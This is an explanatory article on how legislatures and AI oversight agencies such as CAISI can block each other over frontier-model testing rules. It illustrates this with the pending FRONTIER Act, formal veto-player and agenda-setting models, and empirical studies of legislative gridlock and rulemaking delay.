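# Gridlock between AI oversight bodies and legislatures

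## How a legislature and an oversight body can block each other

Political gridlock is a lasting failure to decide. The old policy stays in place because the people and institutions that must agree to change it do not agree on any one change. Political scientists have mostly studied gridlock inside legislatures, but decisions about AI safety usually involve an oversight body as well. An oversight body here means any public agency, office or commission that tests, supervises or regulates AI, whether or not it can give binding orders.

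A legislature and an oversight agency can delay each other because each depends on the other. The legislature can pass a law that requires safety tests, but few of its members could design one, so they normally give an agency the power to write the detailed rules, which lawyers call delegation. The agency may know how to test a model, but it cannot compel anyone to comply until the legislature gives it authority.

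The three most important oversight bodies in this field have very different legal bases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. It is based on executive decisions alone. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured it in June 2025 (House Science Committee, 2026). The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act, a 2024 law that binds companies across the Union. The UK AI Security Institute, a unit of central government, tests models and studies their risks. It has no statute of its own, and in July 2026 the Prime Minister moved responsibility for it to the Cabinet Office by announcement (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*).

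A minister can set up a body like CAISI or the UK institute quickly because no vote is needed. A minister can also rename, move or close it without a vote, and it has no power to make a company hand over a model.

### One safety rule, from bill to courtroom

Suppose that Congress wants every developer of a frontier model to test it for catastrophic risks before release. No federal statute had imposed such a duty by the start of December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026, is a useful example. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, large developers would have to publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, and the very largest would also have to hire a licensed private assessor, called an "independent verification organization". The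 government would not run any tests itself, but the bill has a clause for nearly every stage a testing duty would pass through, and someone can stop the duty at each stage. Political scientists call such a stage a veto point. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement the change requires.

The House sent the bill to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page lists it as pending in Energy and Commerce. A committee chair can usually stop a bill by never scheduling a vote, so nobody has to vote against it. A bill that clears committee must pass the House and then the Senate, where opponents can usually insist on 60 votes out of 100. The president can then veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Any bill still unfinished when the present Congress ends in January 2027 has to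 start again. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and will take control that January. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their Senate seats at 56, four short of 60, and the president is still a Republican.

Even if the bill passes, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to supply much of the detail by rulemaking, the procedure by which an agency writes binding rules under a statute. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would send every rule through the ordinary federal process, in which the agency publishes a draft, takes public comments and answers the important ones in its final version. Three sets of rules would be due within 180 days. The White House can hold up a significant rule for review before publication. Congress can cancel a rule afterwards under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets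 simple majorities in both chambers strike down a recent rule if the president signs their resolution.

How much a missed deadline would matter depends on small points of drafting. Large developers' frameworks would be due one year after enactment, and the statute lists what a framework must contain, so that duty could bind even if the Under Secretary had written no rules. The duty to hire a licensed assessor is more dependent on the deadline, because nobody can hold a licence until the licensing rules exist. One late rule would therefore delay independent verification even though the statute was in force.

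The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce order a particular company to suspend or restrict a model on a written finding that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. An assessor who found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary would only have to consider the referral, so a hesitant Secretary would be another veto point. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding.

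The developer could contest the order at a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify it, and then in the federal courts in Washington. Courts can also strike down the underlying rule or statute. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines the likely grounds. One is the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic or political weight. An agency that imposed tests under an older statute instead of waiting for Congress would be open to this challenge. The other main ground is free speech. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the First Amendment protects software or the output of language models. If the amendment does protect them, requiring approval before release could count as a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it occurs. Unless the court considered the scheme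 neutral as to content, it would expect clear standards, prompt decisions, access to judicial review and the burden of proof on the government.

### Four forms of blocking

A legislature blocks an oversight body mainly by withholding powers, money, or confirmation of its leaders, and it can also block the body later by cancelling a finished rule. CAISI, for example, still has no statute. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, would formally establish it in the Commerce Department if enacted, according to Rep. Trahan's office. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reads the same draft as implying about $100 million a year, and thinks CAISI would be constrained more by having to compete with industry pay for scarce experts. An agency could therefore have every power it needs but lack the people to use them. Of the legislature's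 levers, the FRONTIER Act would remove only confirmation, by letting the Secretary appoint the new Under Secretary without the Senate vote that under secretaries normally need.

An oversight body can block a legislature by failing to issue the rules or standards a statute needs to work. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022 and left a federal agency to define which incidents companies must report. Khan notes that the definition was still unsettled four years later, which left the scope of the reporting duty unclear. She thinks the phrase "critical safety incident" could cause the same dispute in AI. Blame is hard to assign in such cases because the agency may be delaying, a committee may have left it short of staff, or the term may simply be hard to define.

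Sometimes two bodies compete for the same task. On the day the FRONTIER Act appeared, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a powerful AI system after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act gives a similar power to Commerce and makes that power the only way any federal actor may restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so Congress could hardly pass both bills as written. The rivalry extends to Congress, where the Kill Switch bill is before the Homeland Security Committee and the FRONTIER Act is not. Lau and colleagues relay a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Agencies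 also fight over jurisdiction, as they have over CAISI's role in testing frontier models.

Finally, a president, a governor or a court can stop both the legislature and the agency, and not always by formal means. Utah's HB 286 would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents to a state AI office, and it cleared a House committee without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The White House has no vote in Utah's legislature, and the order of events doesn't prove that the letter caused the bill to fail. In Connecticut, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, asked Governor Ned Lamont in May 2026 to veto a broad AI bill,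 but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### Why the default outcome matters

Which side gains from a stall depends on the default outcome, meaning what applies if nobody decides. The formal literature calls this the reversion point. Under a permissive default, a developer may release a model until somebody acts to stop it, so a stall favours release. If the default is prohibitive, a stall keeps the model off the market because the developer must wait for approval. American drug regulation has a prohibitive default, because a company cannot sell a new drug while the Food and Drug Administration is still deciding whether to approve it.

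In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law, which Khan annotated provision by provision. The law would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, once CAISI had the capacity. But CAISI could only recommend changes, and if it missed its deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that such a rule is weakest when the evaluator is most overloaded. She would prefer a different default when CAISI misses a deadline, such as a time-limited extension. She grants that OpenAI's design has the advantage of not putting a single government censor between a company and release.

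A power to stop a release is different from a prohibitive default. Khan contrasts OpenAI's plan with one that Anthropic published eight days later, under which the government could block or reverse deployments that fail its tests. That power does not by itself determine what happens to a model the government hasn't yet tested. The FRONTIER Act combines a strong power to stop releases with a permissive default. Release goes ahead unless the Secretary acts, and because the Secretary's orders expire, it can resume unless the Secretary acts again. A prohibitive default has a legal weakness in the United States. If courts treat approval as a prior restraint, the demand for prompt decisions that Mark and Scher describe would give developers an argument against any agency that delayed deciding on their applications.

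Developers can still face state rules when Congress stalls. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI safety, stays in force while federal bills are pending. But Khan warns that if Congress preempted state law, overriding it with federal law, and the agency then failed to produce its standards, the state rules would be gone before the federal regime could function. In November 2026 Trahan outlined a version of the FRONTIER Act that would let more protective state laws stand, which should narrow that gap.

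### Telling gridlock from refusal

Inaction is often deliberate. When a legislature and an oversight body must both agree to change a rule, they may leave it in place because they both prefer it. If they both dislike the rule but can't agree on a replacement, it also stays in place. An observer therefore can't tell from the unchanged rule alone whether the two bodies are satisfied or deadlocked.

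To tell gridlock from refusal, an observer of AI policy has to ask whether the people with the power to decide took up a definite proposal and answered it, and whether they wanted some change from existing policy. A recorded "no" from people who are content with existing law is a refusal. If they want change but one version after another fails over its terms, that is gridlock. Silence is harder to classify, because letting a bill lapse is an easy way to refuse it. A deadline missed purely for lack of staff is neither gridlock nor refusal, though an earlier budget fight may have caused the shortage.

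On July 1, 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. This was a refusal, because senators rejected a definite proposal, but it doesn't show whether they wanted federal safety tests.

The FRONTIER Act looks more like a case where everyone dislikes the status quo but can't agree on what should replace it. Obernolte and Trahan both put their names to the federal bill. Trahan has since been reworking it to preempt only less stringent state laws, and Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, according to reporting that Lau and colleagues cite. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, had already called federal preemption a "non-starter", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. But gridlock has to last, and the bill was only four months old when Trahan outlined her new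 version. Utah's HB 286 is harder to classify because senators may have changed their minds on the merits after the White House letter, or they may have dropped a bill they still liked.

Whether a blocked bill counts as refusal or gridlock also depends on whose decision is being considered. A president who vetoes an AI testing bill has refused it, but if majorities in Congress still want the bill and cannot override the veto, the system as a whole is in gridlock.

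### What different kinds of evidence can show

Preferences are the hardest part of gridlock to observe. Formal models assume a preferred policy for each veto player and identify the changes all of them would accept. These models can show that gridlock follows from a given set of preferences and rules, but not that real legislators have those preferences. Studies of older regulators cover many decisions over many years, so they can reveal patterns that a single AI bill would not. It is a matter of judgment whether those patterns carry over to an industry with, by Khan's count, roughly five frontier developers.

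Bills, votes and official notices establish what people proposed and where it stopped. They are much weaker evidence of motive, especially when a bill lapses without a vote. Press reports that rely on unnamed sources can provide more evidence of motive, but they are harder to check. A draft law or a company's blueprint is good evidence of what its authors want and how a mechanism is meant to work, but only a record of its use can show whether the mechanism would break a real deadlock.

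## What formal models predict

Formal models of gridlock treat each possible policy as a point on a line. Each decision-maker has a favourite point and prefers policies closer to it. Once a modeller specifies the favourite points, the current policy and the rules for changing it, working out which policies can pass is mostly arithmetic.

One hypothetical case illustrates all the formal models in this section. Suppose Congress is deciding how strictly developers must test frontier AI models before release, on a scale from 0 (no tests) to 10 (the most demanding tests anyone has suggested). The House majority wants 6. The pivotal senator, whose vote decides whether a bill gets the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster, wants 5. The president wants 3, and nothing changes unless all three agree.

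If the current policy is 2, the president, whose favourite point is 3, will accept any change that leaves him no further from it, so his limit is 4. The senator would go as high as 8 and the House as high as 10, but they need the president's agreement, so only a new policy between 2 and 4 can pass. If the current policy is 4, nothing can pass, because the president would accept only a laxer rule and the other two only a stricter one. No policy from 3 to 6 can be changed, because raising it would hurt the president and lowering it would hurt the House.

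### Veto players and the room for change

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, gave this kind of analysis much of its vocabulary. He calls the set of policies that could replace the current one its winset. In the example, the winset of 2 runs from 2 to 4, and the winset of 4 is empty. Tsebelis uses the size of the winset as a proxy for how stable a policy is. If the winset is small, any change will be small too, and the players may decide it isn't worth negotiating. A large winset makes change possible, but somebody still has to propose it.

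Adding a veto player can shrink the winset or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it, because any policy that four players accept is already acceptable to three of them. If the law also required the consent of a budget director who wants 2.5, the winset's upper limit from a current policy of 2 would fall from 4 to 3. A new player who wanted 4 would change nothing, because the president or the House already blocks everything that player would block. The same is true of the pivotal senator at 5, whose removal would leave every range in the example unchanged. The number of veto players is therefore a poor guide to how gridlocked a system is, and the distance between the outermost ones matters more. If the president wanted 2 instead of 3, even a current policy of 2 could not change.

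Tsebelis also considers unity inside each veto player. When policy has more than one dimension, a chamber's members can form majorities in several different ways. He measures how loosely united a chamber is by the radius *r* of its "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the members into two halves. If the current policy lies at distance *d* from the centre of the yolk, the chamber might accept some policies as far as *d* + 2*r* from the centre, while a single person whose preferred policy is at the centre would accept nothing farther than *d*. For a House with *d* = 2 and *r* = 0.5, the limit would be 3 instead of 2. Unity inside a chamber therefore tends to make policy harder to change.

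These models don't show whether policy stability is good or bad. Tsebelis calls himself agnostic, since people want a system that can change policy quickly only if they dislike the current policy.

The model predicts that giving one more body a veto will not make policy easier to change if nobody's views shift. In principle, a country where policy became easier to change under those conditions would refute it. Finding no effect would not, because the new body's preferences might lie between those of the existing veto players. *Veto players in presidential regimes* points out that models of this type with several policy dimensions predict how likely change is, not which policy will result. For that reason too, the fate of a single AI bill is a weak test of such a model.

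### Krehbiel's gridlock interval

The political scientist Keith Krehbiel calls the range from 3 to 6, where no policy can move, the gridlock interval. In *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock*, Krehbiel (1996) argued that rules requiring more than a simple majority predictably produce gridlock, whether or not one party holds both Congress and the White House. In the book that followed, *Pivotal Politics*, he argued that the vote that ends a filibuster and the vote that overrides a veto matter more than the one that gives a bill its bare majority.

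In the MIT course *Introduction to the American Political Process*, Magazinnik sets out the order of moves. The median legislator, who has as many colleagues on one side as on the other, proposes a bill or leaves current policy in place. The senator at the filibuster pivot decides whether to let the bill come to a vote. The president signs or vetoes it, and Congress can try to override a veto.

The pivots can be found by ranking the 100 senators from the one who wants the laxest tests to the one who wants the strictest. A bill to tighten the rules needs 60 votes, so its supporters must win over the 41st senator from the lax end. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes, so they must also win over the 34th. David Brady and Craig Volden, whose *Revolving Gridlock* builds on Krehbiel's theory, explain that the president himself is the pivot if he is closer to the centre than the 34th senator, because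 Congress will then find it easier to satisfy him than to override him.

The example with the president at 3 therefore holds only if the members whose votes an override requires want 3 or less. If they wanted 4, Congress could override his veto. A policy of 2 could then rise as far as 6, and the interval would start at 4. The example also leaves out filibusters against looser rules. Loosening the rules needs 60 votes as well, and if the 60th senator from the lax end wanted 7, the interval would extend to 7.

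Brady and Volden apply the same arithmetic to the federal minimum wage, which had been $3.35 an hour since 1981. They estimate that the member on whom a veto override depended in 1989 preferred a wage of $4.00. Because $4.65 is as far above that figure as $3.35 is below it, they predict a new wage between $4.00 and $4.65. The Democrats opened with $4.65, President Bush supported $4.25, and the Senate settled on $4.55 that March, all within that range. But the prediction depends on the pivotal member's preferred wage, which nobody can observe directly.

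Party control of the White House matters less in this theory than in most commentary. In 1993 the Democrats held the presidency and both chambers, but Senate Republicans could still use the filibuster to stop or dilute several of Bill Clinton's proposals, including a jobs package. In the testing example, replacing the president at 3 with one at 6 would shrink the gridlock interval to the range from 5 to 6. A policy at 4 could then change, but one at 5 would not.

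Krehbiel's theory makes three predictions that the legislative record could contradict. First, laws should pass with comfortable majorities, usually from both parties. A long run of major laws passed on bare party-line votes would count against the theory, unless they passed under budget procedures that rule out a filibuster. Second, policies inside the interval should stay the same until an election or a change of mind moves one of the pivots. Third, the further a policy lies outside the interval, the larger the change that can follow. Testing the theory is hard because researchers have to locate the current policy independently of whether it changed. If they decide that a policy was inside the interval because it didn't change, the theory can't be proved wrong.

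### Default outcomes and the power to propose

So far, the current policy has also been the one that applies if nobody decides, but the two can differ. Tsebelis remarks that "default solution" would be the more accurate term throughout. Suppose an earlier law provides that tests of strictness 8 will begin on January 1 unless Congress enacts something else. All three players now want a change, because 8 is stricter than any of them likes. The House will not go below 4, which is as far from its favourite point as 8 is, so agreement falls between 4 and 8. The players' preferences and the voting rules are the same as before, and they can now agree only because the default has changed.

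*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models the power of the person who writes a proposal, using a local budget referendum. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a sum that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a level already fixed by law, such as last year's budget or zero. Assuming the official wants as much money as possible, Romer and Rosenthal show that he gets more when the default is worse for voters, because voters who prefer an oversized school budget to no school will approve the oversized budget.

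The other illustration is a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on a new one. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the right size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the old one's condition, as long as the project is worth doing.

The testing example shows how the default and the power to propose interact. The table follows Romer and Rosenthal's convention that an indifferent player votes yes.

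| Default | Changes all three accept | Result if the House proposes | Result if the president proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | none | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 to 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 to 10 | 6 | 3 |

A stricter default doesn't reliably produce a stricter law. When the president writes the proposal, a default of 8 gives him a law at 4, while a default of 10 gives him 3, his favourite policy, because the House will accept it to avoid 10. Similarly, a default of 0 helps a House that wants strict tests more than a default of 2 does. Anyone designing a default to force a decision needs to ask who will draft the alternative.

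Romer and Rosenthal reached a similar conclusion about sunset clauses, which end a programme on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Congress was considering a bill to require federal programmes to be renewed every five years, which its supporters hoped would cut waste. Romer and Rosenthal suspected that it might strengthen the agencies, because few legislators would let an important programme's budget fall to zero, and the agency would often be the one proposing the new budget.

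Romer and Rosenthal also proposed a test using Oregon school districts, which could spend up to a certain amount without asking voters. The formula for that amount used each district's 1916 tax base, so the default varied between districts for reasons unrelated to present needs. They predicted that districts with a low 1916 base would spend more than similar districts with a substantial one. If spending matched what the median voter wanted, the formula should make no difference.

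Romer and Rosenthal's model allows only one vote, with no deals, and assumes that the proposer knows what voters want. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) lets the proposer make a series of offers, each tailored to the policy that earlier votes have put in place. Voters understand her strategy, and she can't commit herself to future offers. If policy can vary in enough ways, as when legislators divide up money, she still gets her favourite outcome whatever the default was. Inside a legislature, then, the default may matter less than Romer and Rosenthal thought. But the result can't extend to a president whose consent is required, because he can keep the default by refusing every offer, so no sequence of votes can leave him worse off than the default would.

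### How an agency anticipates Congress

An agency with rulemaking power moves first, and Congress then reacts. John Ferejohn and Charles Shipan analysed this situation in a 1989 chapter. According to Wikisum's *Ferejohn and Shipan*, a page of student notes that carries a warning about its accuracy, the agency considers whether Congress would legislate against it. The agency may not be very worried, because the committee that oversees it is often sympathetic.

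Suppose that the agency can set any level of testing, and that its rule stands unless the House, the pivotal senator and the president all agree on a law to replace it. Gridlock in the legislature then lets the agency keep any policy from 3 to 6. An agency that wants 5 can set 5, because the House would prefer 6 and the president 3, and neither will accept the other's change. If an agency that wants 9 set 9, all three would agree to replace the rule, with 6 if the House drafted the law and 3 if the president did. So the agency sets 6, and nobody passes a law.

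In his later book *Veto Players*, Tsebelis likewise argues that countries where policy is hard to change tend to have independent bureaucracies. An agency has less freedom when the politicians agree more. If the president were at 5 instead of 3, the agency's range would shrink to the space between 5 and 6.

A committee that can keep bills off the floor also protects the agency. Wikisum's *Shipan* summarises a 2004 article in which Shipan leaves out the president's veto to keep the model manageable. Suppose that, on a numerical policy scale, the committee wants 4 and the full House wants 6. The House will amend any bill it receives to 6, so the committee releases one only if it prefers 6 to what the agency has done. Since 2 and 6 are equally far from 4, the agency is safe anywhere between them. An agency that wants 3 gets 3, even though a majority of the House would vote for 6. If the agency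 wants 9, the committee releases a bill and the House sets 6. Without the committee's gatekeeping, the House in this version would move every policy to 6, leaving the agency no freedom.

These models predict that an agency will sometimes change its policy without any action by Congress. An agency that wants policy at 9 but has set it at 6 should follow the House if an election shifts it to 5.5. An agency that wants policy at 5 and has set it there should not react if the president's preferred policy moves from 3 to 4. The theory would lose support if agencies failed to respond to shifts at the edge of their range, or if Congress repeatedly had to overturn their rules by statute.

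But when Congress doesn't intervene, it is hard to tell whether it controls an agency. Barry Weingast and Mark Moran's 1983 article on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), summarised in Wikisum's *Weingast and Moran*, argues that an agency Congress controls completely will usually look just like one it doesn't control, because the controlled agency gives Congress no reason to intervene. A 1982 article on the Cato Institute's website warns that giving Congress new devices for restraining agencies will achieve little if they are already doing what Congress wants. To tell whether an agency is controlled, a researcher needs to see whether its behaviour changes when politicians' preferences change.

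### Needing approval and surviving disapproval

The agency's range of 3 to 6 depends on its rule standing unless others overturn it. Congress could instead require the House, the senator and the president all to approve a rule before it takes effect. The agency could then move policy from 2 to 4 at most, because the president would reject anything higher, and it could gain nothing if current policy were already at 4.

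| What the agency wants | Rule stands unless all three replace it | Rule needs all three, current policy 2 | Rule needs all three, current policy 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The same disagreement among the same people protects an agency when its rule stands by default, but stops the agency from acting when the rule needs their approval.

A power to disapprove a rule without replacing it is weaker than ordinary legislation because it can only restore the old policy. If the old policy is 2 and the House's preferred policy is 6, the House will tolerate any rule up to 10 before it prefers going back. The Congressional Review Act gives Congress this kind of power, whereas the REINS proposal would require Congress to approve major rules before they take effect.

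The outcome also depends on whether one player can cancel a rule alone. If the president could strike the rule and restore 2 by himself, he would do so whenever the rule went above 4. The agency would then face the same ceiling as if it needed his signature, even though this looks like a disapproval procedure.

Romer and Rosenthal's result also applies when an agency needs the president's approval. Suppose the agency wants tests at level 9 and the president prefers level 3. If the agency can't act alone and the default is 0, he will accept 6 to avoid having no tests. If the agency has standing authority to require tests at level 3, he will approve nothing more. An agency can therefore have less bargaining power with a little independent authority than with none. Romer and Rosenthal found an equivalent effect in local budgets, where most voters can be better off if the official may levy some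 tax without their approval.

### An agency with several principals

In economics, a principal is someone who has the right to direct an agent. A US agency has at least two principals, Congress and the president. Both have a constitutional claim over the bureaucracy, and they often compete to control it (Clinton, Lewis and Selin 2014, *Influencing the Bureaucracy*).

The approval and disapproval cases can be combined for a body inside an executive department. Its significant rules must pass White House review, so in practice it needs the president's approval, but it only needs Congress not to overturn them. If current policy is at 2, the president will approve rules up to 4, and any rule below 3 would prompt all three players to legislate. The body can therefore choose any policy from 3 to 4, while a commission outside the president's control could choose any from 3 to 6. The FRONTIER Act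 would put its new regulator inside the Commerce Department, which on this reasoning would give it the narrower range. A president who appoints an agency's head can also influence its choice within that range by picking someone who already wants 3.

A gain for one principal can also be a gain for the other. Suppose Congress were too busy to legislate and the agency wanted 9. Without White House review, the agency would set 9, which is 3 away from the 6 the House wants. Review would hold the agency to 4, which is only 2 away, so the president's check would leave the House better off as well. If the agency wanted 5, which is 1 away from 6, the same check would make the House worse off.

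Congress is several principals, because more than one committee may oversee the same agency. According to Clinton and colleagues, some scholars have predicted that more committees with overlapping jurisdictions will increase congressional influence, and others that they will reduce it. Both can be right in different settings. Extra committees mean more people watching the agency, but each committee may leave the work to the others, or they may issue contradictory instructions and let the agency choose the one it prefers. A finding in either direction would refute only one version of the theory, and the general claim that an agency has several principals would still be compatible with nearly any result.

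### Where the assumptions matter

A model with only one scale, for strictness, does not let the players trade one issue for another. A second scale can measure preemption, from 0 if federal law displaces no state AI laws to 10 if it displaces them all. The current policy is 4 on testing and 0 on preemption. The House wants 6 and 0, the senator 5 and 5, and the president 3 and 8. Nothing can pass on testing alone, but a package of 5 on testing and 1 on preemption brings everyone closer to what they want, with the president accepting stricter tests to get some preemption. In straight-line distance, the House goes from 2.0 away to 1.4, the senator from 5.1 to 4.0, and the president from 8.1 to 7.3.

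With three players and two issues, the only policies that cannot be changed are those inside the triangle connecting the players' favourite points, and this policy lies outside it. The calculation assumes that everyone will trade one issue against the other at the same rate, which is not true of someone like Representative Roy, who calls preemption a non-starter.

Linking issues can also stop a bill. In September 1988, Republican senators were filibustering a minimum wage increase. Their leader, Bob Dole, said they first wanted action on President Reagan's twenty-five pending nominees for federal judgeships. The Democratic leaders concluded that the filibuster could go on indefinitely and dropped the bill, as *Revolving Gridlock* recounts. A model that included only the wage would leave out part of what the two sides were bargaining over.

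The models also assume that everyone knows what everyone else wants. Suppose current policy is at 2, and the House believes that the president wants 4 when he wants 3. The House would expect him to accept a bill at 6, but he would veto it. Policy would stay at 2 although a bill at 4 could have passed. The House's wrong guess would have caused what looks like gridlock to an outside observer. If preferences were common knowledge, vetoes would be rare, since few people would spend months on a bill they knew would fail. Brady and Volden allow for politicians who would rather fight and lose than not fight. In 1988 the Democrats expected a filibuster or a veto of the minimum wage bill, and brought it up partly to embarrass George Bush.

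Legislators do not know exactly what a policy will do. Brady and Volden think this uncertainty gives legislators a reason to leave things alone when the public seems content, but that they will take a chance on a policy they do not fully understand when the public thinks matters could hardly get worse. On that account, a serious AI accident could lead legislators to pass a testing law even if none of them had changed their preferred policy.

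In the basic models, delay does no harm and the current policy stays the same until someone replaces it. Real policies can drift as conditions change. The minimum wage stayed at $3.35 through most of the 1980s while inflation reduced its real value, until that value fell out of the gridlock interval and an increase became possible. A rule that named particular safety tests could drift in the same way, from 4 to 2, as AI models gained abilities that those tests didn't cover. Congress could then act, but it could at most return the policy to 4.

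Drift also gives the House a reason to wait. If it legislates when the policy has slipped to 2, it gets a policy of 4. If it waits until the tests are worthless and the policy is effectively 0, it gets 6, its preferred policy. This counts as a success for the House in the models because they leave out what happens while the tests are failing.

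## What studies of older regulators found

Researchers have tested these models on labour laws, wildlife rules and many other decisions unrelated to AI. Their figures are good evidence of how many laws and rules appear and how long each one takes, but much weaker evidence of the causes.

### Veto players and the number of laws

Tsebelis (1999), in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, tested his own theory. In a parliamentary system the veto players are, for practical purposes, the parties in government. He predicted that a coalition would pass fewer significant laws if it had more parties or if those parties stood further apart. He also expected more laws from a government that lasted longer, and from one whose views differed more from its predecessor's, since the latter would inherit more policies it disliked.

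He studied laws and decrees on working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries between 1981 and 1991. To separate important laws from minor ones, he compared a database of the International Labour Organization with an encyclopaedia of labour law, whose contributors mention mainly what they think matters. The results supported his predictions, but they come from one field of policy, and a count of laws passed doesn't show how many others were wanted. If a government passes two labour laws in four years, it may have blocked ten others, or nobody may have wanted more.

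Sarah Binder, who studies the US Congress, measured gridlock as the share of salient issues on which Congress failed to legislate. She used New York Times editorials to list the issues between 1947 and 1996. If the Times had raised 40 issues and Congress had acted on 18, the score would be 55 percent. Conflict inside Congress, including disagreement between the House and the Senate, seemed to matter at least as much as conflict with the president. As Binder explains in Brookings' *Going Nowhere*, she compared the causes using a statistical model that also accounts for ideological diversity among members, the public mood and how long a new majority had been in the minority. She varied one factor at a time, from well below its average to well above it, and recorded how much predicted gridlock changed.

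Scholars disagree about how much divided government, meaning a president of one party facing a Congress that the other party at least partly controls, affects lawmaking. David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* counted important laws from 1946 to 1990 and found nearly as many per Congress under divided government as under unified government, about 12 compared with 13. Krehbiel's theory, which emphasizes filibusters and vetoes, would predict this. Howell, Adler and colleagues (2000) sorted laws more finely by importance and found that divided government reduced landmark laws by about 30 percent, had no real effect on laws one step below that and slightly increased the number of trivial ones. The size of the effect therefore depends partly on which laws a researcher counts. A federal requirement to test frontier models before release would probably count as a landmark law, the category where the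 effect was largest.

None of this work isolates a cause very well. Nobody assigns veto players to countries at random, and there were only 25 Congresses from 1947 to 1996, few for a model with so many variables. Binder's score also treats every failure to legislate alike, so it counts refusals as gridlock.

### Whether procedure slows American rulemaking

Since about 1990 many American administrative lawyers have argued that rulemaking has "ossified". They say courts, the White House and Congress have imposed so many demands since the mid-1970s that agencies take years over a rule, abandon it halfway or avoid making rules at all. They blame the courts most. Under the hard look doctrine, judges expect an agency to explain its decision in detail and consider alternatives, and can throw out a rule that falls short. The law professor Richard Pierce reasoned that an agency will seldom make rules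 if it expects each one to take five to ten years and then have an even chance of losing in court.

In a standard example, the federal car safety agency lost six of twelve court cases over its rules but only one over a recall, and it shifted from writing safety standards to recalling defective cars already on the road.

Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, asked whether such stories were typical. They collected the 2,792 rules that the Department of the Interior proposed for public comment from 1950 to 1990 and matched them to 2,718 final rules. They chose Interior because its main agencies had existed throughout that period, whereas the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) dates only from 1970. Interior also regulates many different things, including endangered species, mining, grazing and speech in national parks. They compared proposals made up to 1975 with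 those made later, when the new demands were supposed to have taken hold.

| | Proposals up to 1975 | Proposals from 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Became final rules | nearly 89% | nearly 88% |
| Final within about 200 days | about 80% | about 40% |
| Final within one year | about 90% | about 65% |
| Time until 90% were final | about one year | about two years |

The three timing rows exclude proposals that the department withdrew or never finished. The yearly volume of rules rose by more than half. Yackee and Yackee concluded that the evidence for serious or widespread ossification was mixed and fairly weak.

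That seems right about the number of rules but seems to understate the delays. The share of rules finished within 200 days fell by half, which matters a lot if an agency regulates something that changes quickly. Some of the slowdown came from a change in the department's work after the Endangered Species Act of 1973 gave the Fish and Wildlife Service a stream of contentious decisions that needed scientific evidence. The service finished fewer than 60 percent of those within a year, compared with nearly all of its other rules. But the other main agencies slowed down too, so the act can't be the whole explanation.

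The number of rules seems to have followed what Congress asked for and funded. In 1968 an explosion at a coal mine in Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners, and Congress passed a mine safety law the next year. The Bureau of Mines, which had usually proposed three or four rules a year, proposed 11 in 1970, 21 in 1971 and 12 in 1972. Congress remained unhappy with the bureau, and in 1973 a new agency took over its safety work. Across the department's four main agencies, the two whose budgets grew issued more rules and the two whose budgets shrank issued fewer. Four agencies are too few to prove that money was the cause, but observers could easily mistake an agency short of money or instructions for one paralysed by procedure.

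Pierce replied in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* that people who know an agency's subject should judge whether its rulemaking is too slow, and that a great many of them consider ossification a serious problem. Experts who want more rules may not be neutral judges of that, though taking two years is obviously worse for some rules than for others. Yackee and Yackee grant that particular rules can stall for years, citing the unsuccessful attempt to set federal standards for workplace ergonomics, but they object to treating such cases as typical.

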